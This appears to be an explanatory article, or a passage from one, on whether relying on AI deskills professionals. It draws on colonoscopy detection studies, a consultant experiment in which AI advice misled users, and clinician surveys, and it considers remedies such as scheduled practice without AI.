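Some evidence suggests that patients benefit overall when the software is available. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at clinics for US veterans. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at clinics that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. A patient at a clinic with AI might reasonably not care how well the doctor would do without it. However, most of the extra growths that AI finds are tiny, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software prevents cancer.

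The Polish results offer less support for the reallocation argument. If doctors had simply moved their attention to more valuable work, their results with AI should have been better than before it arrived, and they weren't. But the study didn't measure most of the work that van de Sande and colleagues had in mind, so it can't settle the question.

The main reply is that people still have to manage when AI fails. In the Science Media Centre's collection of comments, the computer scientist Catherine Menon gives the example of a cyberattack that takes a hospital's systems offline. If the doctors have lost their skills by then, patients could be worse off than before the hospital had AI. A small firm could face a similar but less serious problem if its only programmer can no longer fix the website without a chatbot.

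People also remain responsible for checking what AI produces, and they need to do this far more often than AI fails completely. Tsipursky describes an experiment with 758 consultants in which AI improved their work on 18 tasks that suited it but made them less likely to solve a problem the researchers had chosen because AI would get it wrong. These consultants went along with bad advice even though they hadn't lost any skill. Someone whose own judgement has weakened would presumably find it even harder to object. Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, adds that people may feel safer agreeing with AI because they will have to defend their decision if they overrule it and turn out to be wrong.

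Even when a machine usually does a task better, people may still need the skill to catch its mistakes. People can do without long division because calculators almost never make mistakes, and a rough estimate catches most typing errors. But a chatbot's legal advice can be wrong in ways that only someone who knows the law would notice. As chatbots become more reliable, people will need to check fewer answers, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

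Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI and schedule regular practice without it. However, Mori told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

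The Polish study suggests that working without AI may not be enough to preserve doctors' skills. In the months after AI was introduced, the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, so if their skills did decline, this much ordinary practice did not prevent the decline. Practice might help more if doctors also learned what they had missed, perhaps by running the software on a recording afterwards, but none of these studies tested that.
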